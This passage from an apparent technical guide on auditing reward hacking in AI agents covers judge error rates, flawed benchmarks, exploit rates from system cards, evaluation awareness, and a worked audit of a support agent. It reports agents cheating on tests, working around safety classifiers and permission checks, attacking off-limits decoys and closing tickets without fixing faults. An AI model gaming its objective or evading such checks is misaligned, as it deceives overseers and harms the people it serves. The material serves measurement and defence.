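When exploits are rare, wrongful flags affect the estimate most, because nearly all the runs are clean. A negative estimate means that, at the assumed error rates, the judge would be expected to flag more than 37 runs even if none contained an exploit. Either chance lowered the count or the assumed error rates are wrong for these runs.

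The estimate also has a margin of error. With 1,000 runs and exactly known error rates, the 95% interval around 3.4% runs from about 1.9% to 4.9%. But error rates are seldom known exactly. If the developer found the 1% by checking 300 clean runs, 3 of which were wrongly flagged, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. That uncertainty alone could put the estimate anywhere from 1.0% to 4.4%, so it is worth labelling many more clean runs when exploits are rare.

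A judge's error rates have to be measured on the same kind of work it will be used to judge. Zhong and colleagues had models judge known exploits of their impossible tasks. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on the short LiveCodeBench problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The judge missed one exploit because the agent had presented it as a way to keep the software compatible with older versions.

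A change in the agent can also make the correction inaccurate. Suppose the true rate stays at 3.4%, but a new model's reasoning contains less evidence of its exploits, and the judge's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. The judge now flags about 23 runs in 1,000. A developer who still assumes an 80% catch rate would estimate an exploit rate of 1.7% and wrongly conclude that exploits had halved.

If the detector's error rates are unknown, a person can read a random sample of flagged runs and another of unflagged ones. Thaman did this with 50 of each. Three of the flagged runs were borderline false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. By the rule of three, however, zero in 50 is still consistent with exploits in up to 6% of unflagged runs, so if the reported rate is 6.5%, the true rate could be nearly 12%. The unflagged sample needs to be larger than the flagged one, because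 most runs are unflagged and even a low miss rate among them can put the true rate well above the reported one.

### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests can make an agent seem to exploit its objective more or less often than it does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

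In one case, the tests call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a programmer who fixes the bug correctly but picks another name will fail. An agent might guess the name, but this is so unlikely that most passes will come from something else, such as memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software. A user who only wants the bug fixed may not object to that, but it defeats the purpose of a test of programming skill.

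Suppose the tests in the running example rejected three quarters of proper fixes. The agent would still exploit the objective in 4% of attempts, but its chance of an intended success would fall from 4% to 1%, so the unintended share of successes would rise from 50% to 80%.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. The audit found 82 flawed tasks among the benchmark's 500, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of those tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that an incomplete repair passes. A developer who uses an existing benchmark to measure exploits should therefore first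 check which of its tasks an honest agent can pass.

### Exploit rates in autumn 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from developers' own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, both without their usual safeguards.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks an off-limits decoy when stuck on a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
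| Looks for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tries to get past a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The task in the first row is nearly impossible. OpenAI chose the hardest exercises, and GPT-6 Astra solved only 1.3% of them legitimately. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same test. This differs from the system card's figure, perhaps because that figure is for maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI cautions that observing no attacks doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit elsewhere, and the 19% in the second row supports this.

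When no exploits are observed, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the exploit rate that depends on the number of runs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), complain that the system card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. They note that it omits even the number of test items for one internal benchmark on factual errors.

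Anthropic's figures show that rates from tests and from use can differ widely. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a reward hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding tasks, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The corresponding rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored inside the company.

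A completion is one output from the model, and an agent produces many during a task. Runs in *Incident-Arena* averaged 68 steps. If each step is one completion and no task contains more than one workaround, workarounds in 0.01% of completions would affect about 0.7% of tasks. That is far below 20%, as expected when most tasks can be completed honestly, but it is not negligible for a developer who runs thousands of tasks a day. The 0.01% figure also includes only the workarounds that monitors caught.

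Among independent evaluations, Incident-Arena had between 0% and 3.2% of runs in its exploit tier, depending on the judge. The Gray Swan tests that Faisal reported showed far larger differences between models. No single rate describes current agents, so a developer who needs one will have to measure it on their own tasks.

### When the agent recognises a test

All of these rates would be misleading if agents behaved differently when they knew they were being tested, and models can often tell. Fu and colleagues cite research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from real use with an AUC of 0.83. That means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

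An agent's measured exploit rate could be much too low if the agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the tests and never cheats on those. If its exploit rate on unrecognised tasks is e, the evaluator will observe e·(1 − r). With an observed rate of 3.4%, e would be 6.8% if the agent recognised half of the tests, and 34% if it recognised nine tenths. An observed rate of zero can't be corrected this way.

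But recognising a test doesn't always make an agent behave well. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post that criticises the decoy test, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it was being graded in 97.6% of runs but still attacked the decoy in more than half of them. An agent that thinks a task is an artificial puzzle may even cheat more than it would in real work, because it assumes that only the score matters and nobody gets hurt. Recognising a test can therefore make the measured rate of cheating either too low or too high.

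GPT-6 Astra is harder to assess. OpenAI reports that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. If Astra mentions grading less often, it may be thinking about grading less, or only writing about it less. The zero on the decoy test could likewise mean that Astra has learned restraint or that it recognized the decoy.

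OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and a judge raised about 53% fewer serious flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks came from real work, this result is better evidence about everyday coding than the decoy test. However, the judge relied on the models' reasoning, so some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

Most of the evidence so far is about whether models recognise tests, not how much recognition changes their exploit rates. To measure that change, an evaluator could take tasks from real work, prepare two versions of each that differ only in how much they look like a test, and compare the exploit rates. Rates of 2% and 6%, for example, would give an estimate of the effect for that agent on those tasks, provided that the judge's errors are the same for both versions.

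## Auditing a specification from start to finish

A broadband company uses an AI agent to answer support tickets. The agent earns a reward if it closes a ticket and the customer doesn't reopen it within seven days. It has 48 hours to close each ticket, after which a staff member takes over and the agent earns nothing. The intended goal is to solve the customer's problem. The agent succeeds on 20,000 of the 25,000 tickets that arrive each month. The company and its numbers are invented, but an audit of a real specification could follow the same steps.

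### Which means the company accepts

The head of support decides what counts as unintended. Repairing a fault remotely, explaining a setting, correcting a bill and closing a ticket because the customer says the problem has gone are all acceptable. Telling the customer to open a new ticket if the fault comes back is not acceptable. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a paper on detecting and reducing reward hacking through a model's internal representations, gives nearly the same example of a shortcut, in which the agent closes tickets without fixing anything and lets the problems return as new ones.

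The agent could also set the customer's router to restart every night, which hides some faults for more than a week. Fu and colleagues treat a similar case, where a temporary recovery replaces a lasting repair, as an exploit.

Some means are harder to classify. An agent might give a customer a $20 credit without fixing the fault, and the customer might be satisfied. The head of support decides that a credit is acceptable alongside a repair but not instead of one, and writes this down before anyone judges a transcript.

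### Tickets that leave only unintended means

About 1,000 tickets a month concern damaged cables, which an engineer has to repair on site. The earliest appointment is five days away, so the agent can't solve the problem within its 48 hours. Closing the ticket early isn't acceptable either, because closed tickets drop out of the engineers' queue. The unintended actions are therefore a forcing set for these tickets, and the forced share is 4%.

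The general lower bound from the forced share doesn't help here, because the 80% success rate is well below the 96% of tickets that aren't forced. But the company can count unintended successes on cable tickets from its records. Last month the agent "succeeded" on 240 of the 1,000 cable tickets, and the company doesn't need a judge to establish that all 240 successes were unintended.

### Sampling 600 successes

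To find the rest, the company draws 600 successes at random and has a language model read each transcript along with the later records for that line. Earlier checks showed that this judge catches 80% of unintended successes and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean ones. It flags 12 of the 600, or 2%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives

(0.02 − 0.005) / (0.80 − 0.005) = 0.019

About 1.9% of successes are therefore unintended, or about 380 of the 20,000 each month. The 95% interval is wide because there are only 12 flags. It runs from roughly 0.7% to 3.7%, or 140 to 750 a month.

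A staff member then reads the 12 flagged transcripts. Three are clean, six are cable tickets, two involve telling the customer to open a new ticket, and one involves setting up nightly restarts. The nine genuine cases are 1.5% of the sample, and dividing by the judge's 80% catch rate gives 1.9% again. The six cable tickets also fit the company's count of 240, since a sample of 600 should contain about seven of them and the judge should catch about six.

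### A nuisance or a serious harm

Whether 380 a month is too many depends on how much harm each one does. For most customers, each one means another call and another few days of poor service. If a second call costs the company $8, the direct cost is about $3,000 a month. That may justify a cheap repair but not a complete redesign, although the company should also count its customers' time.

Suppose 200 of the monthly successes involve customers whose medical alarm runs over the broadband line. If the unintended share is the same for them, about four customers a month are left with an alarm that may not work, and one of them could die as a result.

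The sample provides very little evidence about this group because it contains only about six such tickets. Even if the judge flagged none of them, the unintended share among alarm customers could still be almost 50%. A bigger random sample would be impractical. To show that the agent produces fewer than one unintended success a month overall, the company would need about 75,000 judged successes with no flags, but the judge would wrongly flag around 375 of them.

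The company therefore shouldn't rely on a rate for alarm customers. It can prevent the agent from closing their tickets and have a person close them after a test call, which is practical at 200 tickets a month.

### Trying a second proxy

The company considers replacing its objective with a survey that asks, ten days after the ticket closes, whether the problem is solved. To compare the two, staff investigate 500 random tickets, including failures, and phone any customer who hasn't answered the survey. The company also runs the agent on simulated customers and instructs it to raise each score by any means it can find.

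| | Closed and not reopened | Customer says it is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among 500 ordinary tickets | 400 | 380 |
| Passes where the problem remained | 28 | 12 |
| Solved problems that failed | 20 | 24 |
| Correlation with solved problems | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Unsolved problems that passed in 100 exploit-seeking runs | 35 | 70 |

The survey is the better proxy on ordinary tickets but much worse under optimization pressure, because the agent can influence the answer directly. Priming people with positive framing before they answer a survey is another of the shortcuts in *From Rebound to Remedy*. The company keeps its objective and uses the survey only to check results, not to reward the agent.

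The 28 false passes include about eight unintended successes. The other 20 or so are honest mistakes that the customer never reported, so preventing every unintended success would still leave most of the false passes.

### How hard to optimise

Further training might make the agent solve more problems or find more tricks. The company could train in short stages and stop before results get worse, as described earlier. It could also limit how far the agent departs from behaviour the company already trusts.

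A quantilizer does this. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between imitating a human and maximising a score. It works as follows:

1. Choose a trusted distribution over plans, such as the way experienced support staff handle tickets.
2. Rank the plans by their expected score on the proxy.
3. Keep the top fraction q, measured by probability under the trusted distribution.
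4. Pick a plan at random from that fraction, in proportion to its trusted probability.

With q = 1, the agent just imitates the staff. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring plan that the staff might ever use. In between, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If D(a) is the trusted probability of plan a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's and h(a) is the harm the plan does, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

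expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under D

Suppose staff use unintended means on 0.1% of tickets. With q = 0.1, the agent does so on at most 1%, or 250 of the 25,000 tickets a month. The rate reaches that limit only if every unintended plan scores in the top tenth, which is quite possible when the tricks keep tickets closed effectively. With q = 0.01, the limit is 10%, which is too high to be useful here.

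Keeping the best of ten samples from the trusted distribution also makes each plan at most ten times as likely, so the same limit applies. But the selected plan averages the 91st percentile, compared with the 95th for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. This agrees with Taylor's result that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

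- The trusted distribution really does little harm. Ten times a small number is small, but ten times an unknown number is unknown.
- Harm is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee survives, in a weaker form, if the value the proxy misses has an upper limit. If the proxy can underrate plans without limit, quantilizers lose their guarantee, and only pure imitation keeps one.
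- The agent chooses a complete plan once. If it applies q = 0.1 separately to each of ten steps, some ten-step plans could become up to ten billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.
- The agent samples from the trusted distribution itself. A model that learns from staff transcripts only approximates it, and may get the rare plans badly wrong.

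Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a proxy that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent gamed. The quantilizers achieved higher true rewards than that agent in all three. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for the pinball game, which wasn't where quantilizers did best. For the broadband company, imitating its best staff is therefore a serious alternative to any optimisation.

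A developer can also use data to set the limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy, an optimised but untested policy, and a tolerance for harm. The method caps how much more likely the new policy may make any action than the safe policy does. To estimate the harm at a given cap, it uses records of the safe policy, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often.

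The method starts with a cautious cap and raises it only while every cap so far meets the tolerance, with an extra allowance for error. Simply picking the boldest policy whose estimated harm looks acceptable would favour policies whose harm was underestimated by chance. In one of the paper's experiments, on designing biological molecules, moderate control improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work. The guarantee concerns average harm and assumes that the environment doesn't change. Rare harm is also difficult to estimate because there are few examples of it. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 staff records would contain about ten.

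### Choosing a repair

The company can choose from four kinds of repair, and the cases it found in the sample are the best guide to which one it needs.

| What the audit finds | Repair to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks have no acceptable route | Repair the environment | The agent overuses the new route |
| A few recognisable tricks | Add requirements | They reject good work, or the agent finds another trick |
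| The proxy often ranks bad results above good ones | Replace the proxy | The new one fails under pressure |
| Unintended successes rise with training or selection | Limit optimisation | The agent also gives up real improvements |

Cable tickets account for 240 of the 380 unintended successes, so the company changes the environment first. It adds an outcome in which the agent books an engineer, tells the customer the date and hands the ticket over. The agent earns its reward if the engineer confirms that the visit was necessary. Without that condition, the agent could earn the reward by handing over every ticket.

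There is good evidence for giving agents a way to report a faulty task instead of exploiting it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checkers or test data. Some runs included a tool for reporting the fault, a written policy against cheating, or both. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test files.

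| Change | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool alone | 15.0% |
| Written policy alone | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

Combining the tool and the policy eliminated hacking in six of the eight models, with no detectable effect on how many problems the models solved. All the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. The test used just nine problems, with initial hacking rates from 2.5% to 77.5%, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The reports nearly always identified a real fault that somebody could then repair.

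The company needs requirements that rule out the remaining 140 or so unintended successes. It now counts any contact about the same fault within 30 days as a reopening, whatever the ticket number, and takes away the agent's permission to schedule restarts. It enforces both changes in software because instructions alone would be weaker. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found, in small samples, that agents invented replacements for missing software components less often when told not to, but some broke the rule just after quoting it.

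Before adopting the requirement, the company checks that it wouldn't fail an agent for good work. Some old lines develop a new fault every few weeks, and an unrelated fault on day 20 shouldn't cause the agent to fail. So staff, not the agent, decide whether two faults are the same.

### Measuring again

The company needs a fresh sample, because it chose the repairs by looking at the old one. It also has to wait, since nobody can tell whether a ticket has succeeded until 30 days after it closes.

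Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, recommend two tests after a repair: replaying the recorded exploit to confirm that it no longer works, and having agents attempt the task afresh, with their successes judged by the original standard. Replay alone isn't enough. They found that one patch blocked a recorded exploit but left the same hidden information accessible by another route. If the exploit no longer works but no fresh attempt succeeds legitimately, they describe the task as sealed but not yet fit for use, because the repair may have blocked the honest route too.

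The judge reads 600 new successes and flags none. By the rule of three, the rate of flags is below about 0.5%. The judge catches only 80% of unintended successes, so the company divides by 0.8 and gets an upper limit of about 0.6% on the unintended share, or 125 a month if there are still 20,000 successes a month. If nothing had changed, a sample with no flags would have been extremely unlikely.

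But the result is a little too good, because a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of clean successes should flag about three in 600 even if the agent never cheats, and has only about a 5% chance of flagging none. The company may have been lucky, or the new transcripts may differ in a way that makes the judge less likely to flag anything, including real tricks. The company can find out by mixing 50 known unintended successes into the next batch. If the judge catches around 40 of them, the limit of 125 is reasonable for tricks of those kinds.

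Where an unintended success is a nuisance, 125 a month would cost the company at most about $1,000, and it can stop there. The same limit would still allow about one a month among the alarm customers, so the company has to keep the rule that a person closes their tickets.

The company should also compare the number of successes before and after. If an agent gives up a trick without finding an honest solution, it fails the ticket, and a measure that counts only successes excludes that ticket. The unintended share then falls even though the agent solves no more problems than before.

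### Passing requirements the agent has never seen

An agent can meet the 30-day rule and still mistreat customers in ways that no rule mentions. In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose testing for this by describing the intended goal as a large collection of specific requirements, training the agent on some of them and checking whether it also meets others that it has never seen. Developers already hold back examples to check whether a model has learned from the rest or just memorised them, and this test holds back whole requirements instead.

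Each requirement has a distribution of cases, a loss that measures how badly the agent does on one case, and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. For example, the support agent might be required to give customers the correct repair date when tested on cable faults, with errors in at most 2% of cases. Doing better than the threshold gets no extra credit, so excellent billing answers can't make up for wrong repair dates. A rare situation can have its own requirement, so that failures there aren't hidden in an average over ordinary tickets.

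The simplest guarantee works like an entrance exam. The developer fixes the agent, draws n unseen requirements at random, tests each on k fresh cases and accepts the agent only if it passes them all. Suppose the losses run from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to reject any agent that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one by mistake. The theorem then asks for

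k = log 2 / (2 · 0.1²) ≈ 35 cases per requirement

n = 2 · log(1/0.05) / 0.05 ≈ 120 requirements

If the agent misses a requirement by that much, it fails a 35-case test at least half the time. A randomly chosen requirement therefore exposes a bad agent with a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the chance that 120 such requirements all fail to expose it is at most 0.975¹²⁰, or just under 5%.

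This takes only 4,200 cases. Measuring the difference between the agent's performance on training requirements and on the whole population takes many more. To estimate it within 0.1 at the same confidence, the paper's basic method needs about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 cases. The measure here is the average squared amount by which the agent exceeds its thresholds.

The margin of 0.1 is too wide when the harm is serious. An agent could leave almost 10% of alarm customers with their alarms disconnected and still be within the margin, even though the requirement allows none. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the number of cases per requirement to about 3,500, and the total to over 400,000. The test can also reject a good agent, because one that performs exactly at its threshold will often fail by chance.

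A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only the collection the requirements come from. If nobody at the company has thought about customers who don't speak English, neither the training requirements nor the unseen ones will cover them. A hundred near-copies of one requirement add very little. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI system to propose requirements, but warn that it may have the same blind spots as the agent.

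They also give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements the agent is failing. Under strong assumptions about the learning process, the resulting mixture of models meets every training requirement. It is an open question how many training requirements an agent needs before it will also meet unseen ones.

### How an audit can fail

An audit can miss unintended means that nobody listed. The company's rule against new tickets covers only contact about the same fault, so the agent could still persuade customers to cancel their contracts, leaving them no reason to report anything. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) advises "pre-gaming" a measure by imagining how people would exploit it before using it. The company could pay some of its support staff to try to exploit the measure, and run an agent with the same instructions. Manheim warns against answering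 each idea with a rule that dictates exact methods, because this removes discretion that people need to do the job well.

The next agent may also behave very differently from the one the company sampled. Luo and colleagues judged successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro and measured the share of passed tasks on which a model had deliberately exploited the benchmark. That share rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. It was 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions were not identical and some groups contained fewer than 50 tasks, but changes this large make last year's rate a poor forecast.

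The judge's error rates may not carry over to a new agent either, so the company has to measure them again.

Sometimes the agent's surroundings change while the agent and its objective stay the same. If the company stops taking engineer bookings at weekends, a cable ticket that arrives on Friday night can't be honestly resolved within 48 hours, so forced tickets return.

Finally, the audit's own measure can become a target. If the company trains the agent to avoid the judge's flags, the agent may learn to write transcripts that get past the judge. Using the judge as a filter has a similar effect. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that choose the highest-scoring output among those a learned safety check accepts. The chosen output can be an unsafe one that the check missed, especially if such outputs are common or score very high.

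People can game the measure too. A manager whose bonus depends on a low number of flags has a reason to choose a lenient judge. Manheim gives the example of a British reading test for six-year-olds, which began as a way to find children who needed help and soon became a way to grade their teachers and schools. The safest course is to use the number of flags to decide what to investigate, and to reward nobody for it. Where it must carry some reward, Manheim offers several ways to make gaming harder:

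- **Use several measures that fail in different ways.** A second judge who reads the same transcript will miss whatever the transcript leaves out, but a phone call to the customer may not.
- **Keep some details secret or random.** The company can avoid announcing which tickets it will check by phone. Secrets leak with repeated use, so it should change the checks from time to time.
- **Choose some of the criteria afterwards.** This makes gaming difficult but can seem unfair, so the company should fix the procedure in advance and let an outsider apply it.
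- **Set a standard instead of rewarding every improvement.** A team that has to stay below 0.6% has less reason to hide cases than one that earns more for each flag it avoids. It may also stop trying once it gets there.

Manheim also recommends setting a date for reviewing any metric, along with events that trigger an earlier review. For the support agent, these events should include a new model, a new tool, a change to the time limit and any sudden rise in the success rate. Such a rise could mean that the agent has become better at solving problems or that it has found a new way to keep tickets closed.
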